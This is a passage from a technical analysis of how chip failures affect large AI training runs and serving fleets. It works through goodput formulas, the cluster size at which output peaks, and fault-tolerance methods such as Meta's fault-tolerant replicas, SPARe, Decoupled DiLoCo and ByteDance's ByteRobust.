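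The lengths of the outages give the same result. The job needs 10 minutes without a failure to restart. Because some attempts fail and start over, an outage lasts 13.4 minutes on average. The job then runs for an average of 18 minutes until the next failure, so it is running 18/(18 + 13.4), or 57%, of the time. This is a better estimate than 44%, but it leaves out the time needed to detect failures and assumes that checkpoints take almost no time. A job that saved only every 33 minutes would often fail before its next checkpoint, and its goodput under the full formula would be 20%.

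The job's useful output, measured in chips that never fail, is its size times its goodput:

output = N · e^(−N·r·R).

Adding chips increases the first factor and reduces the second, since a bigger job fails more often. The derivative with respect to N is (1 − N·r·R)·e^(−N·r·R), which is zero at N = 1/(r·R). Beyond this size, interruptions from each extra chip waste more computing than the chip adds. A failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips means r is one failure per 1.8 million chip-minutes. With a recovery time of 10 minutes, output peaks at 180,000 chips.

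The curve flattens well before the peak. A run on 180,000 chips has a goodput of 1/e, or 37%, so it does the work of about 66,000 perfect chips, while a run on 100,000 does the work of about 57,000. The extra 80,000 chips increase output by only 15%.

If poor upkeep triples the failure rate, the job size that gets the most work done falls by two-thirds, to 60,000 chips. A job on 100,000 chips would then do the work of 19,000 chips that never fail, while a job on 60,000 would do the work of 22,000. The operator would train faster by taking 40,000 working chips out of the job and using them as spares or for serving.

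These peaks assume that recovery takes 10 minutes at any size, but Meta found that reconnection takes longer on larger clusters. If reconnection time keeps growing at the rate Meta measured between 16,000 and 98,000 chips and everything else stays the same, output peaks at about 120,000 chips instead of 180,000. This estimate extrapolates from two measurements, so it is only a rough guide.

### Eighteen minutes or fifty

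The failure rate matters even more, and Meta's figure of 18 minutes between failures doesn't match the 50 minutes implied by its 32,000-chip job. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in their introduction and production data later on, and they don't show how they derived it in either place.

The 18-minute figure may come from older hardware. At the failure rate of Meta's larger A100 research cluster, 100,000 chips would have one failure every 17.7 minutes, compared with one every 49 minutes at the smaller research cluster's rate. The match could be a coincidence, since Salpekar and colleagues do not mention these clusters when they give the figure. But if the figure reflects a shared A100 cluster in a bad year, it is too pessimistic for a dedicated job on hardware whose early faults the staff have already fixed.

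The table applies four failure rates to a 100,000-chip job with a recovery time of 10 minutes.

| Failure rate | Time between failures | Goodput, 1 − R/M | Goodput, e^(−R/M) | Size at which output peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-chip job | 50 minutes | 80% | 82% | 500,000 chips |
| Llama 3 | 30 minutes | 67% | 72% | 300,000 chips |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 44% | 57% | 180,000 chips |
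| Meta's figure, tripled | 6 minutes | None | 19% | 60,000 chips |

At the lowest of these rates, ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 chips has a goodput of about 80%. Meta expects the same goodput from its fault-tolerant replicas at the 18-minute rate, so the case for replacing ordinary training at this size rests largely on that rate, which has no published derivation. But tripling the 50-minute rate gives a failure every 17 minutes, so an ageing cluster could reach Meta's pessimistic figure even if a new one doesn't.

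An isolated project would probably have far fewer chips, so interruptions would do much less damage. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 10,000 chips stops about every five hours. With a 10-minute recovery, its goodput is 97%, or 90% if the failure rate triples. Slow recovery would do more harm. If the project lost the engineers who understand its recovery software and each restart took an hour, goodput would fall to 82%, or 55% if the failure rate also tripled. Even at 55%, the run would take less than twice as long as it would without interruptions.

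### Whether failures limit the size of a run

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is much more optimistic than Meta. It starts from Llama 3's rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and calculates the share of time lost as C/T + T/(2M), which is lowest at the checkpoint interval given by the Young–Daly formula. For Llama 3, it estimates that writing a checkpoint takes about 2.5 seconds, the best interval is about four minutes, and 2.1% of time is lost.

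Epoch AI then estimates that, with Llama 3's model and storage system, a cluster would need about 70 million chips before failures came as fast as the job could save a checkpoint. If the chips saved copies in one another's memory instead, the limit would rise to about 560 million. Larger clusters would normally train larger models, and when Epoch AI accounts for this, the limit rises to billions of chips or more.

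This is a strong argument that saving checkpoints will not limit the size of training runs, and ByteDance's near-zero pauses support it. However, the formula omits recovery time, which Epoch AI lists among the costs of a failure and roughly estimates at five minutes for Llama 3. With that recovery time and Epoch AI's own failure rate, N = 1/(r·R) puts peak output at 600,000 chips, less than a hundredth of 70 million.

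Faster recovery would raise the peak. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training on surviving hardware, reports an 88-second recovery in a test that combined checkpoints in memory with spares that had already started their software. Repeating lost work took 53 of those seconds. Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 0.23 hours on 131,072 chips, and at that rate 88-second recoveries would take up about 10.6% of the time. But the test used 64 chips, and reconnection alone takes longer than 88 seconds on Meta's largest cluster.

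ByteDance also found that restarts take longer on larger jobs. When Wan and colleagues changed the training code and put the whole job back in the scheduler's queue, restarting took 454 seconds on 2,048 chips and 768 seconds on 16,384. When they kept the servers' software environment running and changed only the code, it took 46 and 65 seconds. Much of the delay at these sizes therefore comes from rebuilding software environments that were still working. This is less clear at 100,000 chips, because every chip in an ordinary synchronous job still has to reconnect.

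Epoch AI is probably right that failures don't prevent larger runs than today's, provided engineers keep recovery short or let the other replicas keep running when one fails. Either approach takes continuing software work. Chip suppliers don't provide that work, but an isolated project could do it itself if it kept the right people.

### What ByteDance achieved in production

Good engineering can limit the time lost to failures without abandoning synchronous training. ByteDance used its ByteRobust system to manage a three-month run on 9,600 chips, which trained a model with more than 70 billion weights and was productive for up to 97% of the elapsed time. A one-month run for a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion weights was slightly less productive, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its more heavily customised code.

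The three-month run had 175 listed incidents. In 128 of them, the system automatically removed the suspect servers and restarted the job. Another 15 were hangs or slowdowns that it also resolved by removing servers, 12 required reverting to an earlier version of the code, and 20 were deliberate changes by engineers. If these were all the stops, the job stopped about twice a day, and a 3% loss comes to roughly 22 minutes per stop.

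The high goodput is thus due in large part to the job's modest size. With a failure every 18 minutes, losing 22 minutes each time would leave a goodput of only about 29%. Meta's 32,000-chip job was similarly productive, at 95% to 97%. It stopped more than nine times a day, so it must have lost only about five to eight minutes per stop.

When ByteRobust can't tell which server is causing a hang, it removes the whole group that shares a pipeline, typically eight servers of which only one or two are faulty. This reduces the time a 9,600-chip job sits idle. The healthy servers can return after testing, but the operator needs enough spares to replace them in the meantime. A project with few spares would have to search longer for the faulty server or continue with a smaller job.

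### Chips that run slowly

A chip that slows down can waste more training time than one that fails outright. If one chip runs at 90% of its normal speed, the whole job may slow nearly as much. Over a day, that would waste up to 2.4 hours, about as long as 14 recoveries of 10 minutes each, without a stoppage to alert operators.

The cause of a slowdown is often hard to locate because computing speed, network traffic and storage traffic drop on every server at once. Meta's tool totals the time each chip spends in exchanges with the others. The slow chip has the shortest total because it arrives last and waits least. Every 10 seconds, ByteRobust compares what the software on each server is doing, and after five rounds it removes the group of servers that has stood out most often. It also monitors temperature, since chips slow down when they overheat. In one case, a diagnostic program caused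 the slowdown by removing a setting that kept the chips' clock speed steady.

Slow chips do less damage in serving than in training. A chip running at 90% speed delays only its own replica, and the router can send that replica fewer requests. In a fleet of 1,000 replicas, the loss is about 0.01% of capacity. An isolated project could therefore keep serving with chips that it would have to remove from a training job.

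### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a faulty chip produces a wrong number without any error message. In training, this silent data corruption can spread to the whole model. The all-reduce combines a corrupted gradient with the correct ones, every replica applies the result to its weights, and the next step starts from those weights.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared the same training on healthy servers and on faulty ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from use. Most errors in individual calculations were relatively small, but some runs on the faulty servers ended up with different weights from the healthy runs, and some had sudden jumps in training error. *TrainSDC* (2026), which proposes a defence, similarly finds that some errors fade as training continues while others cause lasting damage, and that the size of the initial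 error is a poor guide to which will happen.

These faults are common enough to matter on large runs. *TrainSDC* cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that one would affect training every week or two. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 37 such interruptions, about one every two days judging by its overall interruption rate. Only seven servers caused them, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

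Standard tests miss many such chips. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic program caught only 70%. As a last resort, ByteDance reruns a reduced version of the training job on small groups of servers. With 24 servers numbered from 0, it might first test six groups of four neighbours and get wrong results from the group with servers 12 to 15. It then regroups the servers by taking every sixth one, and finds the fault in the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only server 13 is in both groups. Meta has a comparable test that repeats the same training on one server, with all randomness removed, and checks whether the results differ.

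Recovery is easy if the operator catches the error immediately. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) presents a quick check for suspicious weight updates. In tests on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, repeating the latest step after a warning was enough to limit the damage. The method has not yet been tested on models a thousand times larger.

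If the error goes unnoticed for longer, the latest checkpoints may contain it too, and the operator has to go back to an older, clean one. Aupy and colleagues show that slow detection adds to the time lost to every error but doesn't change the best checkpoint interval. (Saxena and colleagues conclude that the interval should be longer than the detection delay, but their formula counts no lost time for delays shorter than one interval, which makes long intervals look better than they are.) Slow detection does change how many old checkpoints to keep, because without a clean one the run has to start again from the beginning. If detection delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of one day, the operator must keep checkpoints going back nearly five days to have a 99% chance of still having a clean one.

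In serving, silent corruption spoils individual answers, because an error in one replica can't spread to the others. In a fleet of 1,000 replicas with equal traffic, one faulty replica produces about 0.1% of the answers. If the fault has damaged its copy of the weights, the operator can reload them from a clean file. The fault may go unnoticed for longer than it would in training, because there is no training error to jump and users may not recognise a wrong answer. The operator can check for faults by sending the same test prompts to one replica at a time, with randomness turned off, and comparing the answers while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

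## Choosing a training method that continues through failures

An operator can lose less time to failures by restarting the whole job faster, or by making training replicas less dependent on each other so that fewer chips stop when one fails. Reducing dependence generally saves more time, but it requires more memory or computing, or makes the quality of the finished model less certain. The main studies of these methods assume that failed chips soon return to service or are replaced, which an isolated project can't count on.

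### Standby servers

The least drastic option is a small pool of standby servers. It keeps training fully synchronous and cuts only the time needed to find replacement chips. ByteDance's four spares for 1,024 servers add only about 0.4% to the job's hardware.

The job still stops completely, and every chip has to reconnect and get through a slow first step no matter how quickly the spare arrives.

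### Elastic resizing

With elastic resizing, the job doesn't wait for a replacement. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, which describes a system that keeps training on fewer "slices" after a local failure. A slice is a block of TPU chips that the system can add or remove as a unit. When a chip fails, the system removes the slice containing it, redistributes the job across the remaining slices and continues with a smaller batch. Once the slice works again, the system adds it back.

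The whole job pauses for both changes. The Google paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second pause includes copying the training state to the returning replica. That state is about three times the size of the model because the optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight.

In a simulation of 150,000 chips, each interrupted once a year on average, resizing raised goodput from 72% to 88%, with pauses of tens of seconds for each resize. The simulated failures came every three and a half minutes, about five times as often as in Meta's pessimistic estimate for 100,000 chips. But the simulated restarts were also quick. A goodput of 72% without resizing implies that the job lost only a little over a minute to each failure, compared with up to 10 minutes at Meta. Resizing would save more on a cluster with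 restarts as slow as Meta's, provided the pauses for resizing stayed short.

### Fault-tolerant replicas

Meta's method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of chips in one building. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep their connections and continue training. Salpekar and colleagues call this fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism (FT-HSDP). Chips in the same position in different replicas hold the same part of the model and exchange gradients at the end of each step. Replicas communicate directly during a step only through this exchange, so Meta had to make only this part of the communication software tolerate failures.

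NVIDIA's NCCL library runs its exchanges from the GPU, which is fast but poorly suited to complicated decisions such as whether to drop a member or retry after a network error. Meta's replacement moves those decisions to the server's ordinary processor and leaves the data transfer to the GPU. It was about as fast as NCCL in tests. (Standard software is catching up. Lee and colleagues note that NCCL and PyTorch, the most common training framework, now support shrinking a communication group to its surviving members.)

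When a chip fails, the system works as follows:

1. The other replicas wait for the missing gradients. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, they treat the failed replica as gone.
2. In each surviving replica, a lead chip checks whether every chip finished its exchange. If so, the replica updates its weights and moves on. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step, which is safe because no weights have changed yet.
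3. The surviving replicas form a new exchange group and continue training.
4. The failed replica gets a replacement chip, restarts its software and reconnects internally. This takes about 10 minutes.
5. At the start of each step, every replica reports which step it is ready for. Suppose that three replicas are ready for step 100 and the repaired one had only got to step 96. It copies the weights and optimiser values from the end of step 99 while the healthy replicas train step 100.
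6. At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the repaired one contributes zero. All four apply the same total to the same weights, so they start step 101 with identical models.

The zero gradient lets a repaired replica rejoin with little extra work. The weights it copies already include the steps it missed, so it needs only the gradient total from the current step. In most replicated computer systems, a returning member has to repeat the work it missed while the others wait or slow down. The repaired replica later resumes its share of the training data where it left off, so no text is skipped.

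Meta tested the full system once, on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 replicas of 8,192 chips. Before any failure, the system trained as fast as ordinary synchronous training. The researchers then killed one replica. They report that the method cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, but they did not measure the 3 minutes or the 80% directly.

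In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. A system that smooths power use caused 45 seconds of the first stall, and a software bug caused another 45. The engineers have since found remedies for both, which should reduce the total to about three minutes, but they had not repeated the test. To get 80%, they assume a failure every 18 minutes, followed by 3 minutes of stall, 7 minutes on 11 of the 12 replicas and 8 minutes at full speed:

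(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%.

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%. With the stalls that Meta measured, the correct formula gives 72%.

When failures during a recovery are allowed for, the 44% figure for ordinary training rises to 57%, but the 80% figure hardly changes. At this failure rate, the method probably raises goodput from 57% to between 72% and 80%. With a failure every 50 minutes, the rate Meta's 32,000-chip job implies for a cluster of this size, the method would raise goodput from 82% to about 93%.

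The main drawback is higher memory use. An ordinary job can divide the optimiser's values among all its replicas, but each fault-tolerant replica needs a full set. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but each replica would have fewer chips to hold the same values. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise, and can move optimiser values to the servers' main memory when the chips run short of space. Fetching one gigabyte back takes about 60 milliseconds.

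Dropping a replica also means that some updates are computed from less text. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 H100s with mixture-of-experts models that apply 3 billion weights to each token. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, and did so twice in 11,000 steps. The training error fluctuated more than in an uninterrupted run, but after the same amount of text they could not distinguish the two runs by their error or by their results on separate sets of code, reasoning, maths and general text. Scaling the size of each weight update by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. They acknowledge that results from 256 chips may not hold for 100,000, but almost nobody could afford to repeat the comparison at that size.

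### Redundant computation

SPARe, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, keeps the gradient complete by assigning each portion of the batch to several replicas. In one of their examples, nine replicas each have a queue of three portions. Normally, each replica computes the first portion in its queue, and together these cover the batch. When a replica fails, its portion is still in the queues of two others. Every surviving replica then computes two portions per step, and the software reorders the queues whenever the first two portions in each queue no longer cover the whole batch. The job needs a full restart only when all the replicas assigned to the same portion have failed.

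With N replicas and r copies of each portion, the job survives on average about

Γ(1/r)/r · N^(1−1/r)

failures, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For 600 replicas and 20 copies, this is more than 420 failures. Plain replication, in which every replica computes all its portions at every step, would survive as many but need 20 times the computing. SPARe needs about 2.8 times on average.

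Even so, after a single failure under SPARe, every survivor does double work, so training runs at about half speed until the next full restart. FT-HSDP with 12 replicas loses only a twelfth of its speed, and only until the failed replica returns. SPARe is therefore worth considering only if an ordinary job would waste more than about half its time and the operator insists on a complete gradient.

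Lee and colleagues simulated a case that meets the first condition, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and a full restart that takes an hour. Ordinary training with checkpoints completed no more than a few steps. With 600 replicas, plain replication at its best took 4.3 times as long as a run without failures, while SPARe took 2.5 times as long, which is 42% less time than plain replication. SPARe took 52% less time with 200 replicas and 40% less with 1,000. The simulation did not include FT-HSDP, which would have been a more demanding comparison than plain replication.

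### Decoupled learners

All the methods above combine gradients at every step. DiLoCo, an earlier method from Google DeepMind, combines the replicas' work much less often. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps. The system then calculates how far each learner's weights have moved, averages the M movements

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

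and treats the result as a gradient. A second optimiser uses it to update the shared weights, from which all the learners continue. This greatly reduces network traffic, but in the original version the learners wait for one another at each exchange, so one failure can still stop them all.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in April 2026, removes the wait. A synchroniser running on ordinary processors keeps the shared weights, and the learners train without waiting for it. In their experiments, the weights form 24 fragments, and the synchroniser handles one fragment per step. It waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The quorum was usually one. If the network has time to spare, the synchroniser then waits slightly longer so that more learners can contribute. It weights each contribution by

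w = tokens × (tokens/steps),

where both counts start from the learner's last update to that fragment. A learner that processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps counts for a quarter as much, and an absent learner counts for nothing. The synchroniser sends the merged fragment back, and each learner swaps it in and continues.

A learner that returns after a long absence copies the weights and optimiser values from a healthy learner, which keeps training in the meantime. The returning learner then applies the updates that arrived during the copy.

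In a test that mixed two types of TPU, a synchroniser that waited for all eight learners achieved a goodput of 84%. A quorum of one with no extra wait raised goodput to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, so chips can evidently stay fully busy while the model learns less. Adding the short extra wait brought the score back to 37.0 without reducing goodput.

The simulation that tested elastic resizing also tested decoupled learners, again with each chip interrupted once a year on average:

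| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Goodput, neither method | Goodput, elastic resizing | Goodput, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

These chip counts are simulated. The researchers generated a failure schedule for an imaginary cluster and trained real models on roughly a thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever the schedule removed a slice. Each learner also resized elastically. The gain comes from dividing the cluster, since eight learners on 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as a single elastic job on 150,000.

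The assumed failure rate is also three to ten times what operators usually report. At the reported rates, a real cluster would need 4 million to 12 million chips to fail as often as the 1.2 million simulated ones. Elastic resizing alone would achieve about 88% goodput on 500,000 chips or more, as long as each pause lasted only tens of seconds. Decoupled learners therefore have a large goodput advantage only on clusters far bigger than today's or on much less reliable hardware.

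Model quality stayed close to that of ordinary training without failures. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. With eight learners and failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. For a mixture-of-experts model that applies 2.8 billion weights to each token, the text averages were the same and the image average was 0.6 points lower.

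Other results were more mixed. After the same further training, the 5-billion-weight model that had faced failures did worse than the one that hadn't on a test of general knowledge (18.3 against 21.4) and better on one of mathematics (28.7 against 23.8). A smaller model lost some quality when the researchers increased the number of learners to 16. The largest models in the quality comparisons had 9 billion weights, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 45 times as many. FT-HSDP is the safer choice for model quality, because its replicas start each step with identical weights and only the batch size varies.

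### A direct comparison and a rule for choosing

*FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compares simpler recovery methods on the same hardware: eight V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. It reports results for 142 combinations of training layout, recovery method and failure pattern, using small models. Most of the methods save the training state on disk, in another server's memory or just before a predicted failure. The comparison does not cover FT-HSDP, SPARe or DiLoCo.

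Without any recovery method, six of eight layouts halted when one chip died. Of the two that continued, one had a central server that accepted gradients from whichever chips replied within five seconds, and in the other, each chip averaged its weights only with its neighbours. After the failure, the neighbour-averaging layout processed 18% more samples per second because some chips had fewer neighbours to wait for, but the model learned no faster.

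The halted layouts took about 600 seconds to detect the failure, which is PyTorch's default time limit. When Aljbab and Barrak set the limit to 30 seconds in one of these layouts, detection took 30 seconds. In that layout, the three main ways of saving state differed by less than a second in restore time, so shortening the time limit saved far more time than choosing the fastest of them would.

Their rule for choosing a method is to minimise the expected total time,

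T = T₀(1 + O) + F · (D + R + L).

T₀ is the time the run would take without failures or protection, O is the slowdown the method causes, and F is the expected number of failures. For each failure, D is the time to detect it, R the time to recover and L the work lost. A method must fit in memory to be considered. A method that adds ΔO more slowdown than another but saves time ΔC per failure is worth using only when the average time between failures is shorter than ΔC/ΔO.

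In the researchers' tests, saving copies in another server's memory slowed training by 3.8%, compared with 0.5% for saving to disk, and made restoring 138 milliseconds faster. Saving to memory would be worthwhile only if failures came about every four seconds. The rule applies at any size, but these numbers come from small models and mostly from calculation, since the researchers observed recovery directly in only 10 of the 142 combinations.

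A method might slow training by 5%, perhaps because it needs more memory, but save seven minutes at each failure. It is worth using if failures come more often than once every 140 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a job would need more than about 22,000 chips to fail that often.

An isolated project with 10,000 chips would therefore gain little from a more elaborate method at first. With 10-minute recoveries, ordinary synchronous training already has a goodput of 97%, and fault-tolerant replicas would raise it to about 99% at best. Standby servers and a short time limit would be enough.

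The case for fault-tolerant replicas becomes much stronger if maintenance gets worse. If failures became three times as frequent and each restart took an hour, the ordinary job's goodput would fall to 55%. With ten fault-tolerant replicas, it would be about 90%, assuming the brief stalls of the whole cluster got no longer. The project would need to get this software working before the engineers who understand it leave. Meta found many of the bugs in its software by emulating the full cluster on ordinary processors. An isolated project could do the same without taking chips away from useful work.

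### When failed chips do not return

Meta's calculation assumes that a failed replica is complete again after 10 minutes. In Google's simulation, failed chips return after a random delay, and in the simulation by Lee and colleagues, every full restart brings back all the failed replicas. Assuming that failed hardware returns is realistic for an isolated project when a reset fixes the fault, as it usually does, but not when the loss is permanent.

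Suppose a project has 10,000 chips in ten fault-tolerant replicas of 1,000, with no spares, and permanently loses 2% of its chips a year. The first loss comes after about two days and leaves one replica a chip short. Training continues on the other nine at 90% of the original speed. If the staff never moved chips between replicas, the last working replica would drop out after about two months on average, with nearly all the chips still working. If they instead use the first damaged replica for spare parts, its 999 healthy chips can cover about five years of losses in the other nine.

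An ordinary synchronous job on 9,000 chips with 1,000 in reserve would have almost the same number of spares and last just as long. Fault-tolerant replicas save time at each failure, but they do not slow the loss of chips. The ability to move healthy chips to where they are needed keeps the run going.

Once the spares are gone, the run loses whole replicas and slows down. With eight replicas instead of ten, each step covers 20% less text, so the run needs 25% more steps to cover the same training data. The staff could restore the batch size by giving each replica more text per step, but then each step would take longer. With five replicas, training takes twice as long either way. SPARe would be a poor fit here because it would make every surviving replica do double work to compensate for one that will never return.

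Meta's small-scale tests suggest that a model can tolerate a reduced batch for thousands of steps. But the missing replicas eventually came back in those tests, and none of these studies trained a model with a batch that only shrank. Changes in the batch seem less of a threat to the model than the extra months of training, during which more chips fail.

However many chips fail, each remaining replica must still hold all the weights and optimiser values, so a replica can shrink only until its chips' memory is full. When only one replica is left, the job is ordinary synchronous training again and depends on its checkpoints, because no other replica has a copy of the training state. The model can then continue training only if enough chips remain to hold that state.

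Decoupled learners would also suit an ageing cluster because they can differ in size and speed, so a group with few or slow chips contributes less without delaying the others. They need roughly a hundredth of the network capacity of ordinary data parallelism. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-weight model on eight learners spread across the United States at about the same speed as in a single data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. An isolated project could therefore keep using healthy chips in separate buildings after losing the fast network equipment between them, provided each building had enough chips to hold the full training state.

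A cluster of decoupled learners loses capacity one group of chips at a time, much like a serving fleet. But each learner needs at least three times as much memory as a serving replica of the same model at the same weight precision, so the same chips form fewer groups. A serving replica is also useful as soon as it can answer a request, whereas the learners must together complete months of work before the new model is finished.

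## Calculating what failures cost a serving fleet

When a chip fails in a serving fleet, the operator loses the capacity of one replica, or copy of the model, until that replica is running again. With eight-chip replicas, the average loss is tiny, even at the failure rate that makes a synchronous training run on 100,000 chips lose almost half its output. But the loss grows with replica size, and some operators spread one replica over hundreds of chips.

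### One failed replica

If a chip fails in an eight-chip replica that is answering several dozen requests, all of those answers stop until other replicas rebuild the lost key-value cache and continue them. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, users with interrupted requests waited an average of 24 to 29 seconds after their original request for the first token of the second attempt. New requests and those already on healthy replicas took about four seconds to produce a first token, compared with about one second without a failure.

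Meanwhile, the failed replica restarts. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Each chip connects to the others and loads its share of the weights. The software then runs trial requests to choose the fastest routines for the hardware, records those routines for reuse and reserves the remaining memory for the cache. On eight NVIDIA B200 chips, this took between 80 and 157 seconds, depending on the model and the serving software, with the weights already in the server's main memory. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 10 minutes when the operator has to start a new cloud server and fetch the weights from remote storage.

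Unlike a training run, a restarting replica has no earlier work to repeat.

### The share of capacity lost

Take a fleet of N chips, divided into replicas of g chips each. If each chip causes r failures per minute, the fleet has N·r failures per minute. Each failure takes g chips out of service for R minutes, so the fleet loses N·r·g·R chip-minutes out of the N that it has every minute. The share lost is

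lost capacity = g·r·R.

The size of the fleet cancels out. A bigger fleet has more failures, but each one takes away a smaller fraction of it.

The formula is an approximation for small losses. If a second failure during a restart makes the replica start over, the exact share lost is 1 − e^(−g·r·R). In synchronous training, g equals N because one failure stops every chip. The table applies the formula to 100,000 chips with Meta's pessimistic rate of one failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes.

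| What one failure stops | Share of capacity lost | Average number of chips idle |
|---|---|---|
| A replica of 8 chips | 0.004% | 4 |
| A replica of 72 chips | 0.04% | 40 |
| A replica of 320 chips | 0.18% | 180 |
| A training run on all 100,000 | 43% | 43,000 |

On average, 0.56 replicas are restarting at any moment, regardless of replica size. If failures are random, all the replicas are up 57% of the time, which is also the goodput of synchronous training at this failure rate. Three or fewer are down at once 99.7% of the time, so a serving operator can maintain full capacity almost continuously by adding three replicas. That takes 24 extra chips if each replica has eight chips, or 960 if each has 320.

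### Software crashes and long repairs

Data from a real fleet suggest that 0.004% is too low for eight-chip replicas, though the true figure is still small. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, who work on NVIDIA's open-source serving software Dynamo, recorded 18 weeks of failures on a production cluster. Its 918 chips ran about 150 replicas, most with eight chips or fewer. The replicas restarted 5,762 times, or 46 times a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. The restarts took up 2,967 of the cluster's roughly 2.8 million available chip-hours, or about 0.11% of its capacity.

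This is 24 times what the formula gives with Meta's failure rate, mainly because the replicas restarted about 18 times per chip-year, whereas large training jobs typically have 0.1 to 0.3 interruptions per chip-year. Most of the restarts don't appear to have involved broken hardware. In 4,443 cases, the replica came back on the same chips and the server reported no serious chip fault that week. Such failures typically happen when programs hang, crash or run out of memory. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues list only three episodes in which chips clearly needed a reset, though they could not classify the other 1,319 restarts.

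For an isolated project, these crashes are a nuisance, but they don't use up chips. The project would get no software fixes from outside, but it could stop changing its software and avoid the settings that cause the most trouble.

Larger replicas could lose more of their time to crashes like these. If crashes rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 320-chip replica with NVIDIA's crash rate would stop about every hour and a half, and five-minute restarts would take up roughly 5% of its time. If replicas of every size crash equally often, the loss stays near 0.1%. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues caution that their data may not apply to replicas that span several servers.

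Long repairs matter more than frequent crashes when the hardware is actually broken. The 10-minute recovery time applies only if the replica can restart on the same chips or on spares. At Meta's pessimistic failure rate, if every failure kept a replica out of service for a day, a fleet of eight-chip replicas would lose 0.6% of its capacity. A 320-chip replica would run for about four days between failures and then wait a day for repair, so it would be down about 20% of the time. An operator with large replicas therefore needs spare servers close enough to join them.

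### Busy periods and shared faults

Average capacity is a poor guide to how long users wait, because the effect of a failure depends on how busy the fleet is. If one of n equally loaded replicas fails, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). The increase is a third with four replicas and 0.1% with 1,000. When Cao and colleagues simulated a failure in a fleet of four, the average wait for the first token rose from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. Only 2.7% of the requests during the recovery had been running on the failed replica. The delays were similar when 16 replicas failed at once in a fleet of 64.

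Cao and colleagues also varied the load on eight real replicas, each with one chip. Losing one replica had little effect at eight or nine requests per second. The average wait during recovery was 1.5 seconds at 10 requests per second and 26.7 seconds at 12, though the fleet was probably near its limit at 12 even without a failure.

A test by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues shows why waits grow so quickly. They ran two eight-chip replicas of GLM-5.2, a large mixture-of-experts model, with enough traffic to need both, then stopped one for 148 seconds. The requests were long, with 32,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so the remaining replica's cache could hold only 55 at a time. The cache filled after about 110 seconds, and later requests had to wait for earlier ones to finish. The median wait for the first token rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. The same failure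 would have done little harm if there had been a third replica or if users had been willing to wait.

The formula also assumes that replicas fail independently, but they usually share a router, a control system and the same version of the serving software. A request that triggers a bug in one replica can crash another when the router retries the request there. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 serious production incidents, about 60% of which involved failures in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Cao and colleagues assume that their router and controller stay up, and suggest running duplicates of both. An isolated project should run these duplicates and keep an older version of the software known to be stable.

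### One copy of a model on hundreds of chips

The loss from each failure is small only if the fleet has many replicas. Operators sometimes run mixture-of-experts models on a few very large replicas instead, because each expert can then process tokens from many users together, which uses the chips more efficiently.

Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*, give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used a replica of 40 servers with 320 chips. The figures come from DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model, so the company may use a different arrangement now. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues (September 2026) put the usual size of a replica at between several and several dozen chips, which makes a 320-chip replica an unusually demanding case.

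In many of these systems, some chips handle attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the earlier text and uses the key-value cache. Other chips hold the experts. At every layer, each attention chip sends its tokens to the experts chosen for them and waits for all the results before starting the next layer. The expert chips collect tokens from all the attention chips to process them in one batch. If one expert chip fails, the attention chips wait for results that never arrive, and soon the whole replica stops.

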